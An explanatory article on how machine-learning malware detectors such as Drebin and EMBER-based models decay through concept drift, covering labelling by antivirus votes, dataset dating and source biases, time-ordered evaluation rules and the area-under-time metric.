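# Concept Drift and Adaptive Evasion in Machine-Learning Malware Detectors

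## How learned malware detectors work and why they go out of date

Malware is software that harms the people whose machines it runs on, for example by stealing bank details or encrypting files for ransom. A malware detector labels a file or an app as malware or as goodware, which is software with no malicious behaviour. Older detectors use signatures. An analyst finds a short sequence of bytes peculiar to one malicious file, and the antivirus product blocks every file that contains it. Signatures take a lot of human work and do badly on new malware. According to *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files every day in 2025.

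A learned detector replaces the hand-picked bytes with a statistical model. Engineers train the model on a large collection of labeled files. Training picks out patterns that many malicious files share, so the detector can flag a file that no analyst has looked at. Researchers had built such models for Windows programs by 2001.

A learned malware detector does best on files from the same period as its training data. Its performance falls on later files, a decline researchers call decay. The cause is concept drift, a change over time in the data a detector sees or in how that data relates to the labels. Some of this drift is unintentional, but some is adaptive evasion, where an attacker deliberately changes malware so that a particular detector, or kind of detector, misses it.

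### From file to verdict

*Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes an Android malware detector of the same name that researchers still use as a baseline and that is simple enough to follow by hand. It first collects features, which are measured properties of the file. To do this, it reads the manifest, where every Android app must declare the resources it requests, and disassembles the code. It records what it finds as text strings in eight sets: hardware, requested permissions, app components, the system events the app listens for, restricted system calls, permissions the code actually uses, suspicious calls, and network addresses. For an app that secretly sends premium-rate text messages, the strings include the permission `SEND_SMS` and the hardware entry `android.hardware.telephony`.

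The detector then represents the app as a vector, a long list of zeros and ones with a position for each of the roughly 545,000 different strings that Arp and colleagues found in their collection. A 1 means that the app contains the string. During training, each string is given a weight, positive if it points towards malware and negative if it points towards goodware. The detector adds up the weights of the strings the app contains and labels the app malware if the sum exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more malware through.

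The weights come from a linear support vector machine, which looks for the flat boundary between two groups of points with the widest possible gap on either side. Because the score is a simple sum, an analyst, or an attacker who has the weights, can see which strings pushed an app's score above the threshold.

Drebin uses static features, which it extracts from an app's file without running the app. The analysis took under a second per app on an ordinary computer, but malware authors can change these features without changing what the program does. Packing, for instance, wraps the real code in a compressed or encrypted shell. Arp and colleagues acknowledged that Drebin could miss malware that obfuscates its code or loads it only while running.

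Dynamic features come from running the file in a sandbox, an isolated machine that logs which processes start, which files appear or disappear, and which system settings change. Saul and colleagues argue that these features are harder to disguise than static ones, since the malware still has to do its harm. But sandboxes are slow and hard to run safely, and public collections of behaviour logs are scarce, so most of the research uses static features. Hybrid detectors combine both kinds of feature. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Drift in ML-Based Android Malware Detection* (Sabbah, Jarrar and colleagues, 2025) tests static, dynamic and hybrid detectors.

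Three other detectors appear often in work on drift. One of them, DeepDrebin, feeds Drebin's features into a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Drebin and DeepDrebin for a comparison over five years of apps. By then the list of strings had grown past two million, and they kept the 10,000 with the largest weights, which left performance about the same.

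*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023) introduces a hierarchical contrastive classifier (HCC), which has two parts. The first is an encoder, a network that turns an app's features into a shorter list of numbers. These numbers give the app a position, and similar apps should lie close together. Unusually, training uses family labels, where a family is a group of malware samples that share code or behaviour. Two samples from the same family should be as close as possible, two from different families should be within some distance *m*, and a malicious and a harmless app should be at least 2*m* apart. The second part is a network that turns the app's position into a score between 0 and 1, and the app is classified as malware if the score is 0.5 or more.

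The middle rule is meant to place unknown families near other malware. Chen and colleagues trained an encoder on two families, airpush and fakeinst, without this rule, and about half of the samples from a third family, admogo, landed in or near the region of harmless apps. With the rule, the admogo samples landed in the malware cluster.

Windows malware detectors usually use LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. Their features are usually those of EMBER, such as file headers, imported functions, text strings and the frequency of each byte value. Anderson and Roth's *EMBER* (2018) was the first large public dataset for malware detection, and its untuned LightGBM model beat a then-recent deep-learning detector that worked on raw bytes. Joyce, Zak and colleagues' *EMBER2024* (2025) presents the newest version of the feature set,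 which turns each file into 2,568 numbers.

### Counting the mistakes

Arp and colleagues reported that Drebin caught 94% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of goodware. Suppose a detector with those rates meets 10,000 apps, one in ten of them malware. (Kan and colleagues settled on that share for Android after comparing estimates that ran from 6% to 16%.) The counts come out like this:

| | Flagged as malware | Passed as goodware | Total |
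|---|---|---|---|
| **Malware** | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |
| **Goodware** | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

Recall is the share of malware caught, 940 out of 1,000, or 94%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, 940 out of 1,030, or 91%. The false-positive rate is the share of goodware wrongly flagged, 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.93. F1 is low if either one is low. For example, a detector that flagged every app would have perfect recall but an F1 of 0.18. Accuracy is much less useful, because a detector that flagged nothing would be right 90% of the time.

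Precision and F1 depend on the proportion of malware in the test set. Saul and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro 500 behaviour reports from malware and 500 from goodware. It caught 96.2% of the malware and wrongly flagged 8.8% of the goodware. Its precision on this evenly split sample is 92%, slightly better than in the table above. If only one in ten reports came from malware, precision would fall to 55% at the same two rates, so nearly half the alarms would be false. Saul and colleagues judged the false-positive rate too high for practical use.

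### Where the labels come from

All of these counts depend on knowing which files are malicious. Most research datasets get this information from VirusTotal, an online service that, according to its *How it works* page, checks each submitted file with over 70 antivirus scanners and other tools. Users see each engine's verdict and the name it gives the threat. Researchers label a file by counting how many engines flag it as malicious, using cut-offs that differ between datasets, and derive family labels from the threat names.

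A learned detector therefore reproduces the antivirus industry's collective verdicts, including the errors, and those verdicts take time to form. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 files that no engine on VirusTotal flagged at first but that at least five unrelated products flagged as malicious in a new scan 30 or more days later. Anyone labelling those files on the first day would have marked them as goodware.

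### Three kinds of drift

Most learning methods assume that the files a detector will meet, each with features *x* and a label *y*, come from the same distribution as its training files. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) lists three ways that assumption can fail for malware.

The distribution of inputs, P(*x*), can change while the correct label for any given *x* stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It happens when malware developers rewrite a known family's code to use different system calls. The program still belongs to the same family and does the same harm, but its features now lie in a region where the detector had few or no training examples.

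The share of malware, P(*y*), can also change, which is called label shift. If malware in the table fell from one app in ten to one in a hundred, and the detector's detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, it would catch 94 of 100 malicious apps and wrongly flag 99 of 9,900 harmless ones. Precision would drop from 91% to 49% and F1 from 0.93 to 0.64, even though neither the detector nor the malware had changed.

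The third kind of change is in P(*y* | *x*), the chance that a file with given features is malicious. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family whose features look exactly like those of harmless apps. Adjusting the weights cannot separate the two, so the detector needs other features. A milder change would occur if many harmless apps began to request `SEND_SMS` to confirm log-ins, making that permission weak evidence of fraud. Strictly speaking, only this kind of change is concept drift.

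The three kinds of change are hard to separate in real data, partly because they are mathematically linked. In the example above, the fall in the share of malware also lowered the chance that a flagged app was malicious, so a pure change in P(*y*) also changed P(*y* | *x*). Barbero and colleagues note that it can be extremely difficult to say how much error each kind causes, and security researchers have come to call all of them concept drift.

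Researchers have tried to measure the parts anyway. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) compared each month of the first test year with the training data in two Android datasets. It used one statistical distance for the raw features and another for the patterns inside a trained neural network. The second distance was a loose stand-in for changes in meaning, since those patterns depend only on the inputs and not on the true labels. Both distances grew as the months passed. Perhaps more usefully, drift and loss of performance did not go neatly together. The dataset with Drebin's features drifted further, but performance followed the distances more closely in the other dataset.

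In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared how detector performance is affected by features that did not exist at training time and by changes in how often existing features appear. The changes in frequency caused nearly all the decline, on both Android and Windows. A detector therefore loses little performance just because it has no entry for a new system call.

### Ordinary evolution and adaptive evasion

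Much of the change in malware is ordinary software development. *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) was among the first papers to question the assumption that malware populations are static. It distinguished three sources of change, which Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) summarise in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*. First, malware writers fix bugs, add functions and port their programs to other systems. Second, new versions of their compilers and code libraries leave traces in the finished file, even if the writers changed nothing. The third source, and the only one that is evasion, is packing, encrypting or otherwise disguising programs to get past detectors.

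New malware families add to the drift, and so do changes in goodware as developers update their apps and operating systems gain new functions. Kan and colleagues warn that if the malicious apps in a training set are older than the harmless ones, a detector will treat a new system call as a sign of goodware, because the malware was written before the call existed.

Most of the evidence suggests that drift in malware causes more of the problem than drift in goodware. Alam and colleagues found that detectors' average confidence was consistently lower on malware than on goodware. Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023), in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, compared an ageing detector with versions also trained on selected parts of the future data. They traced most of the performance drop in a commonly used Android dataset to the rise of two malware families, and found that changes in goodware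 had very little effect. Singh and colleagues found no significant drift within the families they followed, though they followed only a few and studied only static features. The last two results suggest that changes in which families are circulating can matter more than changes within each family, at least in the data these groups used.

In adaptive evasion, a malware author tries changes to a file until the detector fails to flag it, and keeps the changes that worked. An ordinary update also changes a file's features, but only as a side effect of the new code, so it may or may not make the detector less accurate. Kan and colleagues describe attacks on machine-learning models as artificially induced, worst-case concept drift.

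A dataset in date order can contain both ordinary drift and evasion, because malware authors were trying to avoid detection long before anyone assembled these datasets. Saul and colleagues cite earlier research which found that malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal and rework them until no engine flags them. These files enter the datasets with a date and a label but no record of why the author changed them. When a detector's recall falls from one year to the next, an analyst cannot tell from the drop alone whether malware authors were evading detectors or just releasing new versions.

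Most of the evasive malware already in the data was written to get past the commercial antivirus products of its day, not a research model trained years later. A detector can therefore do well on this data and still fail against an attacker who targets it specifically. Some labels may also be wrong. EMBER2024 labels a file benign if no antivirus engine flags it, even when it is scanned again a month or more later. Malware that evaded every engine for that long is therefore labeled benign, and a detector that correctly flagged it would be counted as producing a false positive.

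## Collecting dated and labelled samples

To measure decay, researchers first have to collect files and choose a date, a label and a source for each one. These choices can change how fast a detector seems to age. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) compared two respected Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the same years, 2014 to 2018. Transcendent is the collection of 259,230 apps that Kan and colleagues used. Both datasets have dated apps and about 10% malware, but all five detectors did better on APIGraph. For example, Drebin, trained on one year and tested on the next, averaged an area under time (AUT, the average height of the F1 curve over the test months) of 0.88 on APIGraph and 0.72 on Transcendent.

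Much of this research uses AndroZoo, a public archive of more than 25 million Android apps copied from Google Play and other app markets. Its records include several dates for an app and the number of VirusTotal engines that flagged it.

### Which date

A creation date is meant to show when the developer built the app, and is usually the date of the last change to the file that holds the app's code. Attackers can easily alter this date, and Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. A publication date is the day the app appeared on a market, so an app on several markets has a publication date for each. A third-party date is the day an outside collector first obtained the app, such as the day someone first submitted it to VirusTotal or the day AndroZoo copied it.

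Chow and colleagues tested creation dates by rebuilding the malware set from Transcendent under its original rules, with the same number of malicious apps for each month. They drew three samples from AndroZoo as it stood in May 2025 and three from only the apps it already held in 2019. They measured family overlap, the share of later malware that belongs to families already present in 2014, the training year. For 2017 and 2018, overlap was higher in the samples from the 2025 archive. AndroZoo had kept collecting apps with those dates after 2019, and these later additions evidently included more malware from old families. Industry partners confirmed that they still see malware circulating years after it first appeared.

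The 2025 samples would contain more malware similar to what a detector trained on 2014 apps had learned from, so its performance should appear to decline more slowly. Chow and colleagues compared only the malware families here and did not compare detectors' scores. Dating samples by when they were created also misplaces malware that criminals release again. A trojan built in 2014 and republished in 2018 counts as a 2014 sample, although people were installing it in 2018.

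The dates when apps reach third-party repositories can be a poor guide to when a market published them. Chow and colleagues took 430,000 apps published on Google Play between 2021 and 2023 and checked whether they reached VirusTotal and AndroZoo in the month they were published. On a scale where 1 means identical timing, VirusTotal's dates scored between 0.13 and 0.23 and AndroZoo's between 0.24 and 0.76. A steady delay could explain low scores, so the group also used an algorithm that shifts and stretches one timeline to fit the other. Even then, VirusTotal's dates for the 2023 malware fitted no better than random later dates. The group therefore says that anyone modelling a market must use that market's publication dates.

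Windows has no central market that records a date for every program, so the first submission to VirusTotal is often the best date available, though it can be late. For *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected Android malware described in security companies' public reports, and about 6% of the samples were first submitted to VirusTotal after the report had come out.

### How many engines must agree

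APIGraph labelled an app as malware if at least 15 antivirus engines flagged it, while Transcendent required only 4. Files with at least one detection but fewer than the minimum are called grayware, and most researchers discard them. Kan and colleagues put grayware at about 9% of AndroZoo, but its share of flagged apps is much larger because most of AndroZoo is harmless. According to Chow and colleagues, a minimum of 4 excludes over 56% of the apps that at least one engine flags.

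Engines disagree about the discarded malware, and some of it is probably hard for a learned detector to classify too. Chow and colleagues resampled APIGraph with lower minimums and tested HCC, the contrastive detector from the previous section. Over the whole test period, its AUT was 0.84 on the original dataset, 0.83 with a minimum of 4 and 0.77 with a minimum of 2. Over the last 18 months, it was 0.84, 0.79 and 0.68. Strict labelling had hidden much of the decay. On Transcendent, however, changing the minimum made no statistically clear difference, so there is no standard correction.

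Chow and colleagues recommend a minimum of 2 engines because it keeps more of the malware. Kan and colleagues chose 4, following earlier advice on reliable labels. *MH-1M* (2025) reports from experience with eight versions of one dataset, with minimums from 1 to 8, that requiring more engines made the labels more trustworthy but missed much more malware. Since neither group can show that its minimum is right for every dataset, it seems sensible to draw the decay curve at both 2 and 4.

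Labelling a file malicious when just one engine flags it is harder to defend, though popular. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues) reviewed 115 papers that relied on VirusTotal and found that 50 used this threshold. It also tracked 14,423 Windows files that were new to VirusTotal, which 65 engines rescanned daily for over a year. With a threshold of one engine, 42% of the files changed label at some point, compared with 3% with a threshold of two.

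A stable label can still be wrong, so Zhu and colleagues also prepared 356 files whose true labels they knew. Requiring a minimum of between 2 and 15 detections to label a file as malware gave a good balance between catching malware and avoiding false alarms, as long as the goodware was not obfuscated. The test was small, and all its malware came from four ransomware programs. The group also found that some engines' verdicts are strongly correlated, so four detections may amount to fewer than four independent verdicts.

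### Waiting for the verdicts

Engines change their verdicts mainly because their vendors update them. An update accompanied about two thirds of the changes in the daily rescans. Yet 104 of the 115 papers used a single snapshot of the verdicts. *Maat* (2020) points out that VirusTotal doesn't rescan files by itself, so the verdict on record can be very old. It also found that the accuracy of labelling files by a fixed minimum number of detections shifted within four months, especially for recent malware.

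*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) compared the detection counts in AndroZoo's records with newer ones from VirusTotal. Of the 2017 apps it had labelled as malware, 5% no longer had any detections, and 24% had lost more than half of their detections. Of the 2013 malware, 78% had gained many detections. A minimum of 4 detections is therefore not equally strict for every year, and some of the apparent change between years may come from the labels.

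Researchers have not agreed on how long to wait for a sample's label to stabilise. Chow and colleagues relied on earlier findings that labels stabilise within a year, and built their dataset in 2025 from apps published no later than 2023. Researchers who want malware from the current month have to accept less reliable labels.

Waiting also doesn't help with malware that the engines never catch. Bai and colleagues used experts' technical reports instead of votes to label 8,172 malware samples from 187 families. Some samples of one family, Gigabud, had no detections in the VirusTotal results. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a dataset of macOS files, handles this risk by giving a file a high-confidence benign flag only if there is evidence for trusting its origin, even if no engine detects it.

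Family names are even less reliable. Two standard tools, AVClass2 and ClarAVy, combine the names that different engines give a file. They agreed with each other but contradicted the experts on 25% of the samples that both tools could name. This weakens any measure built on families, including the family overlap above. Experts also disagree with each other. Kaspersky and IBM gave one sample two unrelated names, and Bai and colleagues dropped it.

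### How EMBER2024 was built

Joyce and colleagues dealt with many of these problems when they collected EMBER2024. They worked in five steps:

1. Every day for 64 weeks, from 24 September 2023 to 14 December 2024, they picked out files that users had submitted to VirusTotal for the first time that day. They saved the first verdicts within 24 hours.
2. At least 90 days after the first submission, they looked up each file again. If a file seemed benign, they made sure that the engines had rescanned it at least 30 days after submission, and started the rescan themselves if necessary.
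3. They labelled a file malicious if five or more engines without known ties, such as a shared owner or licence, flagged it. They labelled it benign if no engine did, and discarded everything in between.
4. They computed a fingerprint of each file with TLSH, a method that gives similar files similar fingerprints. If a file was too close to one they had already chosen from the same week, they left it out.
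5. They drew files at random until they had 50,500 for the week, half of them malicious. The weekly quota included 30,000 32-bit Windows programs, 4,000 Android apps, 1,000 PDFs and 500 Linux programs.

The resulting dataset contains about 3.2 million files. The first 52 weeks form the training set and the last 12 form the test set. A small extra set contains malware that antivirus engines missed at first.

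The fourth step matters because a malware author can produce thousands of copies that barely differ. Without it, a detector's score for a week might depend mostly on whether it recognised one campaign. But Joyce and colleagues compared files only within a week, so a near-copy of a training file could still appear in a test week and make the test easier than it looks.

### Where the samples come from

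Chow and colleagues also tested how much the app market matters. They collected 15,000 harmless and 15,000 malicious apps from Google Play, and the same numbers from all other markets combined. They used these to build training sets of 20,000 apps, half of them malicious, and test sets of 5,000, about 10% of them malicious. The table gives the F1 of two of the five detectors, averaged over three draws.

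| Training apps | Test apps | Drebin | HCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | Google Play | 0.776 | 0.813 |
| Other markets | Other markets | 0.658 | 0.782 |
| Google Play | Other markets | 0.265 | 0.261 |
| Other markets | Google Play | 0.415 | 0.348 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | Same pairing | 0.899 | 0.936 |
| Goodware from Google Play, malware from other markets | Reversed pairing | 0.082 | 0.076 |

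Apps differ enough between markets that a detector trained on one market does badly on another. The last two rows are more worrying, because they suggest that Drebin had largely learned to recognise the market. It got its best score, 0.899, when all the goodware came from Google Play and all the malware from elsewhere. It treated apps with the usual traits of a Google Play app as goodware and all others as malware. When the pairing was reversed, this rule was wrong almost every time, and the F1 fell to 0.082, below the 0.18 a detector would get by flagging every app.

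The experiment had too few apps per month for a time-ordered test, so it doesn't measure decay directly. But it suggests that a dataset could produce a false decay curve if it takes more of its apps from other markets in later years. A detector's score would then fall even if malware within each market stayed the same.

APIGraph comes close to the misleading pairing. Nearly all its goodware is from Google Play, but only 10% of its malware is, while 82% of the malware is from VirusShare, a public malware collection. (An app can appear in more than one source.) This difference in sources probably explains part of the high scores on APIGraph. In Transcendent, 95% of the goodware and 49% of the malware came from Google Play, which is better but still uneven.

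*Self-Supervised Learning for Android Malware Detection on a Time-Stamped Dataset* (2026) uses goodware only from Google Play. Its malware comes from AndroZoo, where at least 15 antivirus engines had to flag each sample, and from MalwareBazaar, which was added because AndroZoo had too little recent malware. The paper dates the added malware by its first submission to VirusTotal and the goodware by a date from AndroZoo's records. A detector trained on this data could pick up differences in source, and the dates of the two classes aren't directly comparable.

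Analysis tools also affect which samples end up in a dataset. *McNdroid* (2026) kept only apps that all its analysis tools could process, which cut about 1.5 million apps to 858,859. Haque and colleagues also dropped apps that they could not disassemble, and report that obfuscation was often the cause. Some of the apps excluded this way were probably designed to avoid analysis.

### How many samples

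A large dataset can still contain too little malware. Chow and colleagues tried a standard formula for choosing a sample size large enough to represent the population on general traits such as file size and permissions. For Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023, this produced a sample of 26,947 apps, of which only 206 were malicious. Drebin's AUT on this dataset was 0.09.

The group then applied the formula to malware and goodware separately and found that it needed 19,645 malicious apps, or roughly 550 a month. It included nine goodware apps for each malicious one to keep the share of malware realistic, for a total of 196,450 apps. Drebin's AUT was now 0.43, and repeated draws gave almost the same figure. A sample of this size may still miss rare malware families.

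Months with few samples also need checking. The Transcendent dataset has only 75 samples for December 2016, and leaving that month out raises HCC's average AUT from 0.46 to 0.49.

To see how common these problems are, Chow and colleagues reviewed 527 papers and found 42 Android malware datasets. They judged each dataset on the type of date, the mix of markets, the minimum number of engines, the sample size and whether the researchers tested on more than one split by time. Forty of the 42 (95%) broke at least three of the five recommendations. In 33 datasets, the researchers ignored the type of date when sampling, and over half mixed sources. Seventeen were large enough statistically, but no researchers explained their choice of size.

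The 95% figure depends on the group's own standards. The group counts a minimum of 4 engines as a violation, although other researchers recommend that number. Only Transcendent and the original TESSERACT dataset met three recommendations, and two of the survey's authors helped build both datasets. Still, the counts for dates and sources are hard to dismiss, because the experiments show that both dates and sources can change what a dataset contains.

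### What LAMDA and EMBER2024 can show

LAMDA and EMBER2024 are both recent, large and built for studying drift, but they suit different questions.

| | LAMDA | EMBER2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 1,008,381 Android apps | 3,238,315 files in six formats, mostly Windows |
| Period | 2013 to 2025, without 2015 | September 2023 to December 2024 |
| Source | AndroZoo | New submissions to VirusTotal |
| Malicious if flagged by | 4 or more engines | 5 or more unrelated engines |
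| Share of malware | 37% overall, varying by year | 50% every week |
| Named malware families | 1,380 | 6,787 |

LAMDA covers more than a decade, so a researcher can train a detector on 2013 apps and track its performance through many changes in Android and malware. EMBER2024 covers too short a period for that. LAMDA also includes 150,604 malicious apps that are each the only member of their family in the dataset, which makes it useful for studying rare malware.

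LAMDA has little malware from the last few years. Haque and colleagues aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 harmless apps a year, but AndroZoo didn't have enough recent malware with four or more detections. The dataset has 41,648 malicious apps for 2022, 7,892 for 2023, 794 for 2024 and 23 for 2025. Slow antivirus verdicts may be part of the reason.

This strongly affects F1. On LAMDA's yearly totals, a detector that always catches 94% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of goodware, like the one in the previous section, would have an F1 of 0.96 in 2022, 0.74 in 2024 and 0.09 in 2025, even if the features did not drift. Recall avoids this problem, but with 23 malware samples, each missed app lowers it by more than four percentage points. Chow and colleagues also object that LAMDA leaves the biases they identified in place. In AndroZoo as a whole, about 95% of goodware but 30% of malware comes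 from Google Play.

EMBER2024 is better for studying drift over short periods. Every week has the same number of malicious and harmless files in each format, so changes in those proportions can't explain a change in a detector's score. The delayed rescans also make its labels more trustworthy than labels from a single early scan. A researcher can train a detector on the first few weeks and track its performance decline for about a year.

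EMBER2024's fixed quotas hide any real surge or decline in malware. Because half the files are malicious, precision and F1 will also be higher than they would be on an ordinary computer. People tend to submit files to VirusTotal because they find them suspicious, so even the goodware may be unusual. A company therefore can't use EMBER2024 to work out how many false alarms its staff would face.

### Checklist for a new dataset

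- Use the same type of date for malware and goodware, preferably the publication date if there is a market. Record the day you drew the sample.
- Report the minimum number of engines and how many files fell in the gap. Repeat the decay test with a second minimum.
- Rescan apparent goodware after at least 30 days, and save the date of every verdict.
- Take malware and goodware from the same source. If you need several sources, report a score for each.
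- Remove near-duplicates across the whole period, not just within each week.
- Count the malicious files in every test period before you trust its score.
- Report how many files your tools could not process, separately for malware and goodware.

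## Splitting the data by time and scoring the decay

Once the files have dates and labels, researchers decide which ones to train the detector on and which to hold back for testing. The standard method in machine learning is ten-fold cross-validation. Researchers shuffle the dataset and split it into ten equal parts, or folds. They train on nine folds, test on the tenth, repeat this until every fold has been the test set once, and average the ten scores. This works well as long as new data look like old data.

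New malware often doesn't look like old malware, and shuffling the data hides this because every training set contains files from every month. Suppose a family first appears in November 2018 and has 50 samples in a dataset that runs from 2014 to 2018. In each round of ten-fold cross-validation, about 45 of them land in the training set, and the detector only has to notice that the other five look similar. A detector trained in October 2018 would have seen none of them. Kan and colleagues point out that cross-validation will probably put at least one sample of every family in the training set, and one sample can be enough for the detector to recognize many variants.

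Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, call this mistake temporal snooping. It is a form of data snooping, which means training a detector with information that nobody would have had at the time. They reviewed 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least partial data snooping in 73% of them. That figure includes other forms of snooping and fields besides malware, so it doesn't show how many malware researchers made this particular mistake.

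Test data can still leak into the detector after the files are put in date order if researchers use the whole dataset to choose features, remove outliers or set the threshold. Kan and colleagues avoided this leak in feature selection by choosing Drebin's 10,000 strings from the 2014 training apps alone.

Cross-validation is still useful for estimating how well a detector would do if nothing changed, which Chow and colleagues describe as an upper bound. Comparing that score with a time-ordered score gives a rough idea of how much drift lowers performance.

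### TESSERACT's three rules

Kan and colleagues give three rules for a realistic test. They divide the test period into slots of equal length Δ, usually a month, and score the detector separately in each.

1. Every training file is older than every test file: time(*s*ᵢ) < time(*s*ⱼ) for every file *s*ᵢ in the training set and every file *s*ⱼ in the test set.
2. In each test slot, malware and goodware come from the same period: *t*min ≤ time(*s*) ≤ *t*max for every file *s* in the slot, with the same two limits for both classes.
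3. The test set has a realistic share of malware: δ ≈ σ̂, where δ is the average share of malware in the test set and σ̂ is the estimated share among the files the detector would meet in use.

Earlier researchers had already proposed the rule about training files, which covers the dates of the files but not the dates of their labels. Training a detector on apps up to December 2014 can satisfy the rule even if the labels come from antivirus verdicts that only settled in 2015. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) acknowledge that their own time-ordered test is simpler than real use, partly because it assumes that labels are immediate and correct.

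The rule about matching periods stops a detector from scoring well just by treating newer system calls as a sign of goodware. Kan and colleagues say the training set should follow this rule too. Breaking it there doesn't bias the test, but the detector may learn to tell old apps from new ones.

The realistic share of malware depends on where the detector will be used. Kan and colleagues' 10% applies to Android, and they cite research in which most of the web addresses that served software downloads were malicious. Chow and colleagues warn that the 10% figure dates from 2019 and may no longer hold, but they kept it in their own dataset because they had no better source.

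Slot length is a compromise between time resolution and the number of files in each slot. Kan and colleagues suggest months for a two-year test and weeks for a six-month test, if each slot has enough files. With 100 malicious apps in a month and a true recall of 0.8, the measured recall has a standard error of four percentage points, so a four-point dip in one month may be sampling noise.

Arp and colleagues argue that researchers must also keep files with uncertain labels in the test set, since a detector in use has to judge those files too. Kan and colleagues left such files, known as grayware, out of TESSERACT's dataset, so even their realistic scores may be somewhat too high.

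### What the rules did to two detectors

Kan and colleagues measured the effect of breaking the rules by testing Drebin and DeepDrebin in several ways on the Transcendent apps from 2014 to 2018. The realistic test used apps from 2014 for training and apps from the next four years for testing. The table gives F1, first with 10% malware in both the training and test sets and then with 90% in both.

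| Choice of files | Drebin, 10% malware | DeepDrebin, 10% malware | Drebin, 90% malware | DeepDrebin, 90% malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Test files from before and after the training period | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Malware and goodware from different periods | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Correct time order, matching periods | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

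With a realistic share of malware, putting the files in the correct time order cut Drebin's F1 from 0.85 to 0.47 and DeepDrebin's from 0.84 to 0.36. Cross-validation with 90% malware gave both detectors an F1 of 0.98. Even in the correct time order, 90% malware raised the scores to 0.80 for Drebin and 0.84 for DeepDrebin.

Mistakes can also lower scores. When malware and goodware came from different periods, Drebin scored 0.30, well below its realistic score. But in the 2019 conference paper that Kan and colleagues later extended, the same mistake on apps from 2014 to 2016 raised Drebin's F1 from 0.58 to 0.77. Because mismatched periods can raise or lower a score, subtracting a few points won't correct for them.

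DeepDrebin's 0.36 also calls for some caution, because Kan and colleagues report an AUT (average monthly F1) of 0.49 for DeepDrebin and 0.50 for Drebin over the same four test years. The table is therefore weak evidence that DeepDrebin ages worse than Drebin, though both detectors clearly do much worse than cross-validation suggests.

These apps and detectors are old, but the gap between random and time-ordered tests also appears in newer work. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) presents a dataset of the function calls inside Android apps and compares the two kinds of test on a related task, sorting malware into types. Average accuracy fell from 75% with a random split to 56% with a time-ordered one. F1 averaged over the types, with rare types counting as much as common ones, fell from 0.15 to 0.05.

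### How the share of malware changes precision

The earlier example of label shift showed precision falling as malware became rarer. The general formula, where π is the share of malware in the test set, is

precision = (recall × π) ÷ (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π)).

Take a detector with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 1%, and run it on 10,000 files:

| Share of malware | Malware caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
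|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 800 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but in the last one more than half of its alarms are false. Kan and colleagues saw the same pattern in real data. As they removed more goodware from the test set, recall stayed about the same while precision and F1 rose.

Balancing the test set raises F1 more for a detector that produces more false alarms. At a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 10%, F1 is 0.84 when half the files are malware and 0.59 when a tenth are. A balanced test set therefore narrows the gap in F1 between a mediocre detector and a good one, which makes the comparison less informative.

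The threshold also affects these figures, so researchers often compare detectors at a fixed false-positive rate. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a ranking of Windows detectors, uses 1%. This makes the comparison fair on false alarms, but the threshold must not come from the test files, because their labels would not exist yet in real use. In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, Alharbi and Syed (2026) plan to choose a threshold that catches 95% of the malware in a period just before the test, then keep it fixed while testing on EMBER2024. Recall and the false-positive rate can both drift under a fixed threshold, so a report should give both for every month.

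Researchers can change the share of malware in the training set without making the test unrealistic. A larger share moves the detector's boundary towards the goodware, so the detector catches more malware but also raises more false alarms.

### Area under time

A time-ordered test produces a score for each month. The AUT condenses those scores into one number, which makes detectors easier to compare. For a performance measure *P*, such as F1, over *N* test months, Kan and colleagues define it as:

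AUT(*P*, *N*) = 1/(*N* − 1) × Σ [*P*(*k*) + *P*(*k* + 1)] / 2, summed from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1.

The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months and then averages those averages. A perfect detector scores 1. The AUT of the F1 score over 12 months is usually written AUT(F1, 12m).

Suppose a detector has monthly F1 scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.40. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.875, 0.775 and 0.55, and the mean of these averages is the AUT, 0.733. A second detector scores 0.75, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.73. Its averages are 0.74, 0.73 and 0.73, so its AUT is also 0.733.

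| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.733 |
| Detector B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.733 |

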